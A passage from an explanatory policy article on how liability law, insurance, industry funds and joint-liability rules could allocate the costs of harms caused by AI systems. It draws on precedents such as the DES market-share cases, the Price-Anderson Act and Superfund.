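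California's highest court dealt with a similar problem in 1980. Women whose mothers had taken the drug DES in pregnancy developed cancer years later and could not tell which company had made the pills. The court let them claim from the manufacturers in proportion to their shares of the market. Under a similar rule for AI, developers could pay a third of each loss if AI raised the number of break-ins from 100 to 150. But judges would need a reliable estimate of how much AI had added to the crime and whose models the criminals had used.

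A company also cannot pay more than it owns. In *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, the Institute for Law & AI recommends expanding punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, to cover catastrophes that nobody can insure. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. It could not pay $90 billion of the damages, so it ignores an expected cost of $90 million a year. If the same carelessness causes a $10 million accident once every ten years, a court would have to add $900 million to each award to make the company bear that cost. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, which would allow about $90 million.

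Open-weight models, which anyone can download, make it harder to stop misuse and to compensate victims. A company that sells access to a model has a contract with each customer and can cut off those who misuse it, but the publisher of a free model may not know who has it. The victim of an attack needs no contract to sue, but the European directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A firm that builds such a model into a commercial product is liable for its defects, but there is no such firm when a criminal runs the model directly.

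Some harm is spread across so many people that no one person's claim is large enough to justify a lawsuit. Fake videos, for example, might make millions of people a little less able to trust what they see. A state can sue on the public's behalf, as California did when it accused OpenAI of creating a public nuisance. American states and cities used similar claims against companies that made and distributed opioid painkillers, and won settlements worth more than $50 billion in total.

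### Insurance and industry funds

A law that requires companies to carry insurance helps solve the bankruptcy problem. If the product builder in the example had carried enough insurance, the factory owner would have recovered everything under either rule. Insurers can also charge careless companies more. Norhashim's *AI Governance Roundtable #1* reports that participants thought insurance worked best with good information about the risks, and worried that insured companies might manage their risks less carefully.

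AI also makes insurers' losses happen together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay about $10 million and will almost never pay more than $20 million. If all the firms use the same model and one fault would cause all the losses, the expected payment is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. An insurer that can't hold that much in reserve will exclude the risk or decline to insure the firms.

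American nuclear operators share accident risk under the Price-Anderson Act, first passed in 1957. Each plant buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country contributes up to about $160 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. The act caps the industry's liability at that total and leaves Congress to decide who pays for the rest.

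A fund collected in advance would grow slowly. A 1% levy on OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, at the rates reported in August 2026, would raise about $1 billion a year, so it would take almost a century to cover a $100 billion disaster. A flat levy would also charge a careful developer as much as a careless one of the same size. The fund could still help people who cannot show which model hurt them and whose claims a single company's insurer would reject. The European directive allows governments to set up schemes for victims of insolvent companies, preferably without public money.

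### Watching partners or avoiding them

A company that may have to pay for its partners' mistakes has a reason to check on them. The user firm in the factory example would want to see the builder's test results and proof of insurance before buying. Norhashim reports that banks, which answer directly for failures in the AI they use, already negotiate specific terms with developers. Most smaller customers have to accept standard terms because there are only a few developers to buy from.

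Joint liability can also drive careful companies away, because victims sue whoever has money. A rich, cautious firm might refuse to work with start-ups, or put its risky projects in a subsidiary with few assets. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated that companies' efforts to avoid liability had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980, though other changes in those years may explain some of the growth.

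The American Superfund law of 1980 shows why such rules need careful drafting. Courts held owners and operators of polluted sites jointly and severally liable for the cleanup, often regardless of fault. In 1990 an appeals court suggested that a bank could be liable if it was merely able to influence how a borrower handled its waste. Banks then had a reason to stop supervising polluters or to stop lending to them, and buyers avoided old industrial land. In 1996 Congress protected lenders that stayed out of day-to-day management, and in 2002 it protected buyers who investigated a site properly before purchase.

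AI law would make a similar mistake if it punished customers for demanding test results, or evaluators for having the power to stop a release, by treating these as signs of control. The 2002 rule rewards buyers for checking. An AI law could likewise limit a company's liability to its own share of the loss if it had checked its partners properly, and hold it liable for the whole loss if it had not.
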